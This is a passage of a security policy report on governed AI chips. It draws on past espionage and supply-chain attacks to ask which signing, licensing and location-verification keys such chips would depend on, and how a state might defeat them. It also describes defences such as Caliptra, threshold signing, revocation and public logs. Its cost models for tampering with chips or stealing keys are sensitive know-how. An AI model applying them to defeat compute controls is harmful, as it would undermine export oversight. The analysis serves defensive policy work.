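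Press reports based on unnamed sources are the weakest evidence, but they are often the only evidence of who was responsible. Some claims about a case can therefore be much better supported than others. For example, someone almost certainly replaced Juniper's constant, but it is only probable that the Chinese group APT 5 did it.

### Do agencies choose the cheapest quiet route?

In most of these cases the attackers chose a method that was less expensive or less likely to expose them than an alternative. Christopher Soghoian told The Intercept that "the NSA's hackers are way busier than its mathematicians". The Intercept also points out that GCHQ could have burgled a factory or bribed an employee to get SIM keys, but both carry a substantial risk of exposure. GCHQ avoided that risk by collecting badly protected files from internet traffic.

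Known attacks on software show a similar preference. *Breaking trust*, a study by the American think tank Atlantic Council, examined 115 software supply-chain attacks and vulnerabilities from the decade to 2020. It found that attackers who hijacked software updates rarely tried to break the cryptography by force and instead broke into the computers that built or distributed the software. Some attackers did not have to steal a signing key, because in 2016 online sellers offered the most trusted kind of signing certificate for up to about $1,800.

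Flame, a spying program that infected about a thousand computers, is a partial exception because its developers used a mathematical attack to forge a Microsoft certificate and disguise the program as a Windows update. They attacked MD5, an old method of making digital fingerprints that cryptographers already knew to be weak, so Flame is not an example of an agency breaking a sound cipher.

Some of the operations were expensive, though cheap relative to what they produced. The KGB's typewriter bug took a lot of money to develop, and Crypto AG's owners paid millions for the company and spent decades running it.

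Agencies also seem to turn to the supply chain when easier methods fail. The Intercept concluded from the Snowden files that supply-chain operations seem to be rare compared with deceptive emails and ordinary malware. According to a 2007 NSA presentation, the agency used them to reach "isolated or complex networks". In 2009 American intelligence agencies expected foreign spies to adopt such "resource-intensive tactics" because classified US networks had become better protected.

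Saboteurs have less need than spies to avoid detection. In 2017 Russian hackers used an update to a Ukrainian tax program to spread NotPetya, which wiped computers around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage. Israel's pager operation also became obvious as soon as the pagers exploded.

The idea that agencies choose the covert route that takes the fewest resources is hard to test properly, because the published documents seldom include the options an agency rejected or its reasons. Without these, someone can always find a reason to think the chosen route took the fewest resources.

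### Does a shared secret reach further than an altered device?

Stealing shared secrets compromises more devices for the same work than tampering with each device. The Soviets bugged sixteen typewriters over more than seven years, whereas GCHQ's software found more than 100,000 SIM keys in twelve weeks of intercepted messages.

But attackers often want only a few of the devices they can reach. In 2018 hackers obtained two signing certificates from the computer maker ASUS and used them to send malicious updates to nearly a million machines. The Atlantic Council's *Deep impact* reports that they were looking for 600 particular computers. A year earlier, hackers infected more than two million computers through CCleaner, a popular clean-up program, and then installed further spyware at about 20 technology companies. The group with Microsoft's key is known to have read only a tiny share of the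 accounts it could have opened.

The number of devices is also a poor guide to their intelligence value. One Syrian router gave the NSA access to a national mobile network, whereas most of the keys in GCHQ's trial came from a Somali phone company that the agency had not been interested in.

A stolen shared secret can also become useless everywhere at once. Microsoft took only days to invalidate its stolen key, but the Americans had to find the bugged typewriters one by one, and any they missed would have kept transmitting.

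### Do victims find out by themselves?

The owner of the compromised product or secret discovered the problem first in only two of the nine cases, RSA and Juniper. The number rises to four if customers count as victims, because the State Department discovered the intrusion at Microsoft and FireEye discovered the one at SolarWinds. It is therefore fair to say that vendors seldom discovered the problem first, but "seldom" is too strong for victims in general.

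Victims of ordinary break-ins are somewhat more likely to find out on their own. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher reports that the victim first found the evidence itself in 52 percent of the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43 percent a year earlier. Outsiders told the victim in 34 percent, and in the remaining 14 percent the attackers announced themselves, as ransomware gangs do. These figures leave out every intrusion that nobody noticed, so the true share of victims who find out unaided must be lower.

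The intruders typically went unnoticed for 14 days, but for 122 days in espionage cases. Several of the operations in the table lasted for years, partly because a thief who has copied a key can keep using it after leaving the network.

The quick discoveries, at RSA and the State Department, happened where the intruders had to act on a monitored network. An eavesdropper with a SIM key only has to listen, which leaves nothing for the victim to find.

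A victim can still examine the equipment, as Argentina, Egypt and Italy did with their Crypto AG machines. They found that the ciphers were weak but not who had weakened them. Gemalto similarly noticed attacks on its network in 2010 and 2011 but could not identify the perpetrators, according to ITPro's *NSA & GCHQ SIM card hack*, and connected the attacks with the NSA and GCHQ only after the leak.

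### Defences that seem to have worked

The Soviet Union and China protected themselves from Crypto AG's rigged machines by never buying any. This worked for countries that could make good machines of their own. The CIA's history calls the early 1950s "the Dark Ages of American cryptology" because Soviet, Chinese and North Korean ciphers were almost impossible to break.

Most countries had to buy their encryption equipment, and changing suppliers might not have helped them. A document shown to the Swiss parliamentary committee in 2007 stated that many manufacturers built weaknesses into the equipment they sold to some customers. American intelligence and some of its allies were behind the practice.

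The evidence that protecting keys and equipment in transit works is less clear. Encrypted key files probably defeated GCHQ's software in Pakistan, but the agency had other sources of keys there. The NSA's guarded shipment to Moscow apparently arrived untouched, but nobody knows whether the Soviets tried to tamper with it.

Avast, the antivirus company that owns CCleaner, is a better example. In September 2019 hackers used stolen passwords to get into its network, again apparently to reach CCleaner. Avast was monitoring the network with Microsoft software, which flagged the activity. On suspicion alone, the company held back its next update and renewed its signing certificates.

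### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Outsiders cannot calculate a success rate because only the agencies know how many attempts they made. Failed attempts leave few public traces, and successful ones may still be secret. Former Western intelligence officials told the Washington Post that the CIA used money from Crypto AG to buy a second encryption company and support a third, neither of which has been named. According to an internal American wiki quoted by The Intercept, the BND had set up front companies by 2005 to get access to the supply chain for computer components, but the wiki does not identify the targets.

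The absence of evidence is hard to interpret for the same reason. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, found it "very puzzling" that so few firmware attacks had come to light when researchers kept demonstrating new ones. He thought either the industry was bad at detecting them or attackers used them only against carefully chosen targets.

The sources also affect which countries appear in the record. Snowden and the people who leaked the Crypto AG histories revealed Western operations from the inside, including some that no victim had noticed. There has been no comparable leak from Russia or China, so outsiders mostly learn of those countries' operations when a victim catches them. This could make Western agencies look more patient and skilful by comparison than they are. Victims' silence adds to the problem. Governments that had used Crypto AG's machines said little after the exposure,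 and Swissinfo suggests that commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence.

Even the times in the table are biased. An operation has an end date only if somebody exposes it, so the table leaves out any that are still hidden, including those that have stayed hidden longest.

*Software supply chain security* (Loomis, Scott and colleagues, 2023) lists 168 publicly known software supply-chain attacks and 82 vulnerabilities that could have allowed one. The 2020 edition of the dataset had 82 attacks and 33 vulnerabilities. The dataset is cumulative, so the increase does not mean that attacks became twice as frequent.

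In the 2020 analysis, the Atlantic Council linked 27 attacks to states, almost a quarter of the entries. Leaving out the vulnerabilities, which have no attacker, raises the share to about a third. China accounted for eleven of the 27, Russia for five and the United States for three. The attackers hijacked software updates in eight of the Chinese cases.

American or British agencies probably took part in four of the nine operations in the table above, a much larger share than in the dataset. This difference reflects the sources more than the agencies' activity, because the dataset covers only software and relies on public reports, which concentrate on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its compilers call it a consistent but not random sample and draw no conclusions about how often such attacks occur. It can show which methods recur among known attacks, but not how likely each method is to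 succeed.

### Spying on others and unlocking one's own chips

Most of these operations gave an agency secret access to somebody else's communications. A state that wants to defeat a governed AI chip faces a different problem, because it may own the chip and want to remove its limits.

The owner has far more time with the device. The KGB's typewriter bug took a skilled technician about half an hour to install, by the NSA's estimate, but a state can keep its own chips in a laboratory for years and destroy some of them while learning how they work. This makes laboratory attacks much more attractive. Agencies in these cases mostly had no need for such attacks, so the historical record is a poor guide to how well a state would do at them. Shamir's remark that attackers bypass cryptography may also apply less to an attacker who has the chip in a laboratory.

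A state that unlocks its own chips also has less to hide than a spy, who loses access when the victim discovers the bug. The state is itself the user, so it has to deceive only the vendor or government that imposed the limits. If the chips work offline and the state no longer needs new ones, it may not care whether anyone finds out. Under a treaty with inspections, however, it would have to keep up the deception for as long as the inspectors kept checking.

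In other ways the owner's task is harder. A bug only has to leave the rest of the machine working normally, and it can miss some of the text, as the typewriter bugs did. An unlocked AI chip has to calculate at full speed, often while exchanging data with many other chips. If unlocking it damages its cooling or connections, the state could lose much of what it hoped to gain.

The state would also need thousands of working chips to train a large AI model, whereas the NSA needed only one beacon to call back in Syria. A laboratory attack that has to be repeated on every chip is therefore much less useful to the state, unless it reveals a secret or flaw that all the chips share. This makes shared secrets even more valuable here than in espionage. The hackers who reached a million ASUS machines wanted 600 of them, but a state with a stolen licensing key could use it on every chip it owns.

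The vendor would have less chance of noticing a forged licence. RSA and the State Department caught intruders on their own networks, but a forged licence used inside a foreign data centre leaves no record anywhere else, so the vendor would have to detect the theft of the key itself. Location verification is different because the chip has to answer servers outside the owner's control, and the servers' operators could look for suspicious answers.

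Video game consoles are a closer precedent in some respects. Their owners have long installed extra chips to run software that the manufacturer forbids. But a console maker mainly has to make the modification cost more than the owner would save on games, while a state might pay far more to unlock an AI chip.

The espionage cases apply more directly to a government that wants to monitor or shut down a rival's governed chips. Like the agencies in those cases, it would need secret access to machines that someone else possesses, and it might need to reach only a few of them.

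## Which keys a governed AI chip would depend on

AI accelerators already rely on several secrets that many chips share, and the proposed licences and location checks would add more. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, publishes enough about its systems to show roughly who holds each key.

### Keys in Nvidia's current systems

According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a technical analysis, Nvidia fuses a unique identity key into each of its recent data-centre GPUs, the most common kind of AI accelerator. The GPU derives from this key an attestation key that signs statements about the GPU's firmware. Five certificates link the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate authority, so anyone who trusts the root can check the GPU's signature.

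Unlike SIM card keys, these device keys may not be stored in a file that someone could steal. The switches that connect the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems also have identity keys, and Nvidia states that only the component that holds such a key can read or use it. If this is also true of the GPUs, a thief would have to open each chip in a laboratory or copy its key in the factory.

The certificate keys are a better target. For the same switches, Nvidia manages the root key centrally and stores the key one level below it at its headquarters. Each manufacturing facility has several of its own certificate authorities, which sign individual devices' certificates.

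If someone stole a factory's key, Nvidia could revoke the factory's certificate, but every genuine device certified with that key would then fail the check until it received a new certificate. The root key would be even harder to replace. Some certificates on the devices are also hard to change. In the ConnectX-9 network card, one is stored in write-protected memory at manufacture, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

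The ConnectX-9 can also store certificates from the customer, who could use them to check the card without relying on Nvidia's root. The separate root-of-trust chips in the GB200 switches don't allow this, because Nvidia supports only certificates that lead to its own root.

Nvidia also needs a signing key for firmware. Somebody with this key could sign firmware that ignores a limit, and every GPU that accepts the key would run it. Attestation might still expose the change, because the firmware's fingerprint would not match any version Nvidia had released. A stolen firmware key would therefore be most useful on chips that nobody checks remotely.

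### Keys behind the attestation service

Customers usually check a GPU's signed statement by sending it to Nvidia. According to Nvidia, its attestation service compares the statement with reference values, which are the fingerprints of genuine firmware, and returns a signed token with the result. Two other Nvidia services supply the reference values and report whether a certificate is still valid.

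A thief with the key that signs these tokens could forge one for a GPU that had failed the check or did not exist, much as Storm-0558 forged login tokens for Microsoft's email service. A forged token would not fool a customer who checked the GPU's own statement. Intel offers software that does this locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. If an intruder could add a false reference value, altered firmware would pass even the local check.

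Nvidia runs the attestation service in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that other software cannot read, which makes the token key harder to copy. Like Microsoft's confidential virtual machines, the enclave does not stop the service from signing a result based on false information.

A GPU's attestation covers only the GPU itself. To learn what program is using it, a remote party also needs an attestation from the server's main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes servers in which an Intel processor provides that attestation, so any claim about a training run would depend on Intel's keys as well as Nvidia's. In these servers, confidential computing, which hides data from the server's operator, covers several GPUs and the links between them. In April 2026, Ansari still described this multi-GPU coverage as unsupported.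 The coverage brings attestation of large training runs closer, though such a run can use thousands of GPUs in many servers.

### Keys that licences would add

With offline licensing, a chip would need a public key to check its licences, and someone would have to hold the matching private key. The holder could be the vendor, a regulator, or a group of governments that approves licences unanimously or by majority. In one version Ansari describes, a GPU drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires.

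A design by James Petrie, a researcher on compute security, would depend heavily on its licensing key. It spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, and each block stops an essential part of the circuit when its licence runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Someone attacking the chip physically might have to disable thousands of blocks, but if all the blocks accept the same licensing key, a thief who has that key can satisfy every block on every chip.

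Petrie's blocks store the public key in mask ROM, which is fixed when the chip is made, so a stolen licensing key would keep working unless the designers had built in a spare key.

Each block also generates random numbers to prevent an owner from reusing an old licence. If a weak generator repeated its numbers, the owner could reuse one without stealing any key.

The holder of a licensing key must guard against accidental loss as well as theft. If a fire destroyed the only copy, nobody could issue new licences, and the chips would slow down or stop as their existing licences expired. The holder therefore needs backups, each of which must also be protected from theft.

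### Keys that location checks would add

Location verification usually relies on the speed of light. If a chip's signed answer reaches the server that challenged it, known as a landmark server, after a time t, the chip's distance d from that server can be no more than

d = (300,000 km per second × t) / 2

For example, if a chip's answer reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

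The method relies on the chip's device key, because without a signature any computer near the server could answer in the chip's place. Someone who extracted the key from a smuggled chip could put it in such a computer, but they would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. A thief with one of the certificate authority's keys could instead certify new keys in the names of as many chips as they liked. This would fail if the people running the check had kept a list of each chip's original public key.

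The landmark servers need their own keys to sign challenges and report results. An intruder with these keys could send false measurements without touching the chips.

| Key | Who makes and holds it | What its loss would undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Set during manufacture and kept in the chip | The identity of that chip |
| Factory certificate keys | Nvidia, several for each facility | Proof that a device is genuine, until Nvidia revokes the authority |
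| Root certificate key | Nvidia, managed centrally | Proof that any Nvidia device is genuine |
| Firmware signing key | Nvidia | Any limit that firmware enforces |
| Keys of the attestation services | Nvidia | The results of checks, and perhaps the reference values behind them |
| Main processor's attestation keys | The processor and its maker, such as Intel | Claims about the program using the GPU |
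| Licensing key (proposed) | Vendor, regulator or several governments | The limit on every chip that accepts the key |
| Landmark servers' keys (proposed) | Vendor, regulator or an outside operator | Reports of where chips are |

Nvidia holds most of the keys already in use. An intruder in its systems might therefore reach several of them, and foreign buyers have to trust the company and the government that regulates it.

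### What Nvidia required in December 2026

Nvidia's GPUs do not need a licence to run. In 2025 the company said they contained no kill switches, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But by December 2026 it had begun requiring some customers to report their chips' locations.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces American export controls. It covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single very large data centre can hold.

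Nvidia's location-tracking software was opt-in when the company first described it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). The new requirement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

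Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence depends partly on hardware keys. According to Nvidia, the customer installs a small open-source program on each server, which sends data such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations of GPU, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the program also collects signed statements from the chips, which Nvidia's attestation service checks daily or on demand. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets monitoring but not attestation. For those chips, Nvidia relies on software running on the customer's server, although researchers have demonstrated a location check using the H100's built-in key.

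A signed statement does not show where the chip was. The tool judges location from server data and the delay in the server's communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay is strong evidence only if the chip itself signs the timed answer. Otherwise, a computer at the approved site could answer for a GPU that had been moved elsewhere.

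The tool also cannot stop a chip from working, because the program on the server only reads data. Nvidia enforces the monitoring requirement through its business relationships. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

Customers have a strong reason to comply for as long as they want more chips. Richard Rudometkin, who sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would adopt the tool if promising to use it helped customers get approval. A smuggler who already has enough chips can disconnect them, though the missing reports might then prompt an inspection. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

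### The Chip Security Act

Congress was considering requiring some form of location checking. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion.

The Chip Security Act would not require hardware keys. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, quotes this text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and objects that a company could move incriminating equipment before an inspection it expected. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version, and would have to impose it only "to the maximum extent practicable".

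The dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible has narrowed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the rules, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, though the bill might call for stronger proof of location than that tool provides.

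In early December Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act, one of several chip measures that lawmakers hoped to add to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China.

### CSET's assessment of location checks

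*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, is the most thorough recent assessment. It compares methods by how easily someone can verify the result, how accurate and secure they are, and whether inspectors can repeat them. It favours timed signals of the kind described above, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, over inventory software, video inspections and posting chips in to be checked.

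CSET expects such a system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost it calls feasible but "non-trivial". Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Ansari cites another study that put the whole cost below $1 million over several years, with only a few dozen servers. Either sum is small compared with the price of the chips, so the cost of servers is a weak objection.

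The report also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that regulators let companies try different methods before choosing one. A third party certified by BIS should run the landmark servers, because a chip company that ran them would have a conflict of interest. That third party would then hold the servers' keys, which would give a state that wanted to hide chips another organisation to break into.

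### Two criminal thefts from hardware companies

Criminals have already stolen signing keys from makers of computer hardware. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and took what it said was about a terabyte of data. The files it leaked included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers, along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used the stolen keys to sign malicious software. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers in the group had taken part in its hacking.

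Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove a limit that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming GPUs. The limit was an early example of a built-in restriction on how a GPU could be used. Nvidia had said that the chip, its firmware and its driver checked one another to protect the limit. In March 2021, however, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model, so users could get around it without stealing a key or opening a chip.

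The second theft exposed keys that were much harder to replace. In spring 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message stole data from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, and later published it. The security company Binarly found that the files contained firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116.

Boot Guard, a feature of Intel processors, checks a computer's firmware before the firmware runs. The computer's manufacturer creates the signing key and burns a fingerprint of the matching public key into fuses. Nobody can rewrite the fuses, so the affected computers will accept firmware signed with the leaked keys for as long as they are in use. A criminal still needs a way to install altered firmware on someone else's computer, but the owner of a governed AI chip would already have access to the hardware.

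There is no public sign that a state was behind either theft, or that Lapsus$ obtained Nvidia's keys for GPU firmware or device certificates. The cases show that people with far fewer resources than an intelligence agency have obtained keys from two large hardware companies, but not that a state could steal those particular Nvidia keys.

### Why supply-chain attacks scale

Ansari argues that states would get more from the supply chain than from attacking their chips one by one. The argument distinguishes three tiers of attacker by what they could realistically do:

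- Commercial companies would mostly look for flaws in software, for example by modifying firmware where the signature check is weak.
- Well-funded groups other than states could also measure a chip's power use to work out its keys, or disturb its voltage to make a licence check fail.
- States could open chips, probe their wiring and edit their circuits with ion beams.

Ansari writes that the laboratory methods available to states "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of chips individually would be economically implausible. A backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture would affect a whole production run, and Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states.

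The espionage cases support the second half of the argument, since rigged ciphers and stolen keys compromised whole product lines. The first half is less certain because Ansari gives no cost per chip, and attacks can get cheaper once someone has worked out the method, as with the KGB's typewriter bug.

If an AI chip costs $30,000, a state with 100,000 of them has spent $3 billion and might gladly pay a few thousand dollars more per chip to unlock them. Existing chips might not be hard to unlock, because the H100's security features were meant for cloud customers sharing a machine and do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack.

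### Illustration: tampering with chips or stealing a key

A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the number of chips. The figures here are invented.

Suppose that tampering costs c per chip. Each attempt to steal the licensing key costs K and succeeds with probability p. A thief who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds will need 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of the key is K/p. Tampering with n chips costs cn. Theft is therefore cheaper when

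n > K / (pc)

If breaking chips individually costs c = $2,000 each, and each attempt to steal the key costs K = $20 million and succeeds with probability p = 0.25, a thief needs four attempts on average, at an expected cost of $80 million. Stealing the key is then cheaper than breaking the chips for any state with more than 40,000 of them. If a licence needed signatures from five independent keys, the thief would have to steal all five, at an expected cost of $400 million.

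| Number of chips | Tampering | Stealing one key | Stealing five independent keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20 million | $80 million | $400 million |
| 40,000 | $80 million | $80 million | $400 million |
| 100,000 | $200 million | $80 million | $400 million |
| 250,000 | $500 million | $80 million | $400 million |

With five keys, tampering is the cheaper choice up to 200,000 chips.

The calculation assumes that the state knows how to tamper with a chip and always succeeds. If it first had to spend $50 million developing a method, theft would be cheaper than tampering above 15,000 chips. The calculation also assumes that the thief can try as often as necessary, with the same chance of success each time, and that a failed attempt does not alert the key's holder. Even under these assumptions, $80 million is an average, and a state that could afford exactly four attempts would fail about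 32 percent of the time.

K matters most, and it could be much lower than $20 million. Lapsus$ certainly did not spend that much to breach Nvidia. If an attempt cost $1 million, stealing the key would be cheaper for more than 2,000 chips.

The benefit of having five keys depends on how independent they are. If one company stored all of them on the same network, a single break-in might yield all five with little more effort than stealing one. The benefit also depends on whether the chips require every key or accept any one of them. Nvidia's factory certificate authorities work the second way, since a certificate from any one of them makes a device look genuine, so adding more authorities gives a thief more places to try.

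Revoking stolen keys can make theft more expensive than tampering. Each time the vendor discovers a theft and replaces the key, the thief has to steal the new one. For a state with 100,000 chips, stealing the key three times would cost $240 million, compared with $200 million for tampering. The second and third thefts would probably also be harder, because the vendor would be watching for them. Replacing the key has no effect on chips whose licence check has been disabled by tampering, because they work with any key or none.

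But a revocation affects only the chips that receive it. If a state keeps its chips offline and they can run on forged licences indefinitely, they will keep accepting the stolen key, and the cost remains $80 million.

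## Safeguards for signing keys and shipments

Vendors can defend against most of the thefts and tampering in these cases, but each safeguard blocks only some routes of attack. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, combines several safeguards. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, according to Microsoft's announcement *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). Ansari notes that one proposal for governed AI chips recommends Caliptra or OpenTitan as the basis for the processor that would enforce the limits.

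### Keys made inside the chip

GCHQ's collection of SIM keys and the theft of RSA's seeds would not have worked against chips that generate their own device keys and never export them. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains Caliptra, a chip with Caliptra can do this with its 512-bit starting secret, or the factory can generate the secret in an external device and burn it into the chip's fuses. OpenTitan also lets a chip generate its own secret.

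The boot code in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* tests the chip's random source, for example by checking whether it repeats the same bit 41 times in a row. Such tests can catch a broken generator, but Dual EC's output would have passed.

An attacker in the factory might get a valid certificate for a fake chip without stealing a key. CHIPS Alliance describes an attacker who gets between the chip and the vendor's hardware security module and submits their own public key, which the module would then certify. Caliptra 2.0, unlike version 1.0, protects certification requests against alteration. Vendors could also compare the number of certificates they issue with the number of chips they make.

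Caliptra also has a defence in case someone copied the factory secret. When the chip arrives, the owner can have it burn up to 256 bits of fresh randomness into its fuses. The chip then derives a new identity from the factory secret and this randomness, so a thief who has only the factory secret cannot calculate it. The owner has to register this identity carefully, because the thief can still impersonate the chip until registration is complete.

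### Splitting a signing key

Hardware security modules protect a signing key from theft but not from misuse. With threshold signing, a set number of independent holders must cooperate to produce a signature.

Adi Shamir, who said that attackers bypass cryptography, published the underlying method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to use it. The designer picks a random curve that starts at 7, such as

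f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

and gives each holder one point on it: f(1) = 12, f(2) = 21, f(3) = 34, f(4) = 51 and f(5) = 72. Many such curves pass through any two of these points, but only one passes through three. The first three holders can therefore recover the key:

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

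If the holders rebuilt the key on one computer to sign something, an intruder on that computer could copy it. In threshold signing, each holder instead calculates a partial signature from their own share. With some signature methods, combining the partial signatures using the same weights as above (3, −3 and 1) produces an ordinary signature that existing chips can check. ECDSA, one of the methods Caliptra uses, requires more complicated protocols.

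Threshold signing would have hindered the theft of Microsoft's key, because a single leaked share of it would have been useless on its own. It is most practical for firmware and licences, which vendors sign rarely enough that people can examine each request.

Suppose an attacker has a probability of 0.1 of compromising each of five holders, independently of the others, and needs three. The probability of success is

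10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The three terms are the chances of compromising exactly three, four and five holders. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. The attacker's chance falls from 10 percent with a single holder to less than 1 percent.

Requiring more holders also makes it easier to lose the ability to sign. The last column of the table assumes that each holder has an independent 5 percent chance of losing their share for good.

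| Holders needed | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that nobody can sign any more |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 10% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | Under 0.001% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul an election because it could not decrypt the results. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that the association had split the decryption key among three trustees and required all three shares, but one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his. Graham Turner, an editor at the news site Digit, reports that the association then decided to require only two of the three shares and to write clearer procedures. The people involved were professional cryptographers, so expertise alone is unlikely to prevent such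 losses.

### When the holders are not independent

The figure of 0.0086 is correct only if compromising one holder does not help with the next. Let c be the probability that a single event gives the attacker every share. The total probability is then

c + (1 − c) × 0.0086

If c is just 2 percent, the total rises to 2.8 percent, and most of the risk comes from the single event. Adding more holders would barely reduce the total.

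An attacker can defeat a rule requiring several signers by compromising software they all use. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The thieves had altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions, so each signer approved what looked like a routine transfer. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Holders of an AI chip's licensing key would run the same risk if they all used one program to see what they were signing.

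One organisation may also control more shares than it appears to. Ronin, a network for moving cryptocurrency, required five of nine keys. A single company held four, and the holder of another had allowed that company to sign on its behalf. In 2022 hackers who broke into the company obtained all five and took more than $600 million. If independent holders all bought their security modules from one supplier, an intelligence agency that secretly owned the supplier, as the CIA owned Crypto AG, might be able to get every share.

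A government can get a signature without breaking in if the law lets it order key holders to sign. When three of five holders are in one country, its government may be able to obtain a valid signature and forbid them to talk about it. Placing holders abroad helps only if their parent companies and essential staff are also outside that government's reach.

### Revocation and old firmware

A stolen key can be revoked only if the device already accepts a spare. The fuses of a Caliptra chip contain a hash of a list of the vendor's public keys. The list has four keys for ECDSA and either four or 32 for a second signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The vendor signs each firmware version with one key of each kind, so a thief needs two private keys to forge one. If a key is stolen, blowing another fuse makes the chip permanently reject it, and the vendor signs with the next key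 of that kind.

Spare keys would have helped the owners of MSI computers, which cannot stop accepting the leaked Boot Guard keys. The Open Compute Project, where data-centre companies share hardware designs, requires secure-boot designs to allow keys to be revoked or rotated. Spare keys offer little protection if the vendor stores all the private keys in one place.

Old firmware is a separate problem, because the vendor's signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw. In 2023 criminals were using the BlackLotus malware, which installed an old Windows start-up program with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, but computers still accepted the old program because Microsoft had not revoked it. Microsoft later issued a revocation but left it off by default, because it could stop older backup and installation disks from working.

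Caliptra prevents such rollback with a counter stored in fuses. Each firmware version has a security number, and the chip rejects any version whose number is below the counter, even if its signature is valid. Vendors that control versions in another way can burn a fuse that disables this check, so a buyer would need to find out whether the check is active.

Both defences work best when the owner cooperates, because an owner can keep the fuses from changing by refusing updates. After Nvidia accidentally released the driver without the mining limit, for example, users who wanted to keep mining had no reason to install a newer one. Expiring licences would give the vendor some leverage, because it could refuse to renew a chip's licence until the chip proved it had the latest firmware. The vendor would lose that leverage if the thief had the licensing key.

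### Publishing what the vendor signs

A public log lists everything a vendor has signed. Entries can be added but not removed or changed. The log operator combines the fingerprints of all entries in pairs, repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains, and then signs that fingerprint. Changing any entry would change this final fingerprint. The operator can prove that a file is in a log of a million entries by supplying only about 20 intermediate fingerprints.

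If chips reject firmware without such a proof, a thief with the vendor's key has to publish the forged firmware or steal the log's key as well. Realtek could have spotted Stuxnet's driver in a log because it had never released that driver. But someone has to check the entries, and a dishonest log operator could show different lists to different people. Independent witnesses can reduce this second risk by comparing and signing the log's fingerprints. A log would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the altered update was an official release and would have appeared in the log.

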